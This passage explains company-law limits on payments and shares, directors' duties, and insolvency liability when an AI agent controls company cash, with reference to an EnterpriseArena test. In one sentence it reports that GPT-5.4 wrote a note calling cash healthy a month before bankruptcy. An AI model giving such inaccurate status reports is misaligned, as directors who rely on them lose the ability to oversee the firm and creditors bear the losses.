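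Outside banking, the limits come mostly from company law and a company's own rules. A company tells its bank which people may approve payments, and up to what amount. Large loans usually need the board's approval, and new shares often need the shareholders' approval too. The agent in EnterpriseArena can sell $80M of shares without anyone's approval, which few human finance chiefs could do.

Responsibility also stays with the company and its directors. A tribunal in British Columbia ruled in 2024 that a company was liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. In the UK, the Companies Act 2006 requires every company to have at least one human director and all directors to use reasonable care, skill and diligence. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires every director to be human.

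These duties become stricter when money runs short. Under the UK's Insolvency Act 1986, a court can make directors pay towards a failed company's debts if they kept trading after they should have known that it couldn't avoid insolvency. They have a defence if they took every step they should have taken to limit creditors' losses. Courts consider what a reasonably careful director would have known, so directors might not be protected if they relied on an agent's note that cash was healthy, like the one GPT-5.4 wrote a month before bankruptcy. Directors who give an agent charge of the cash should get statements directly from the bank.
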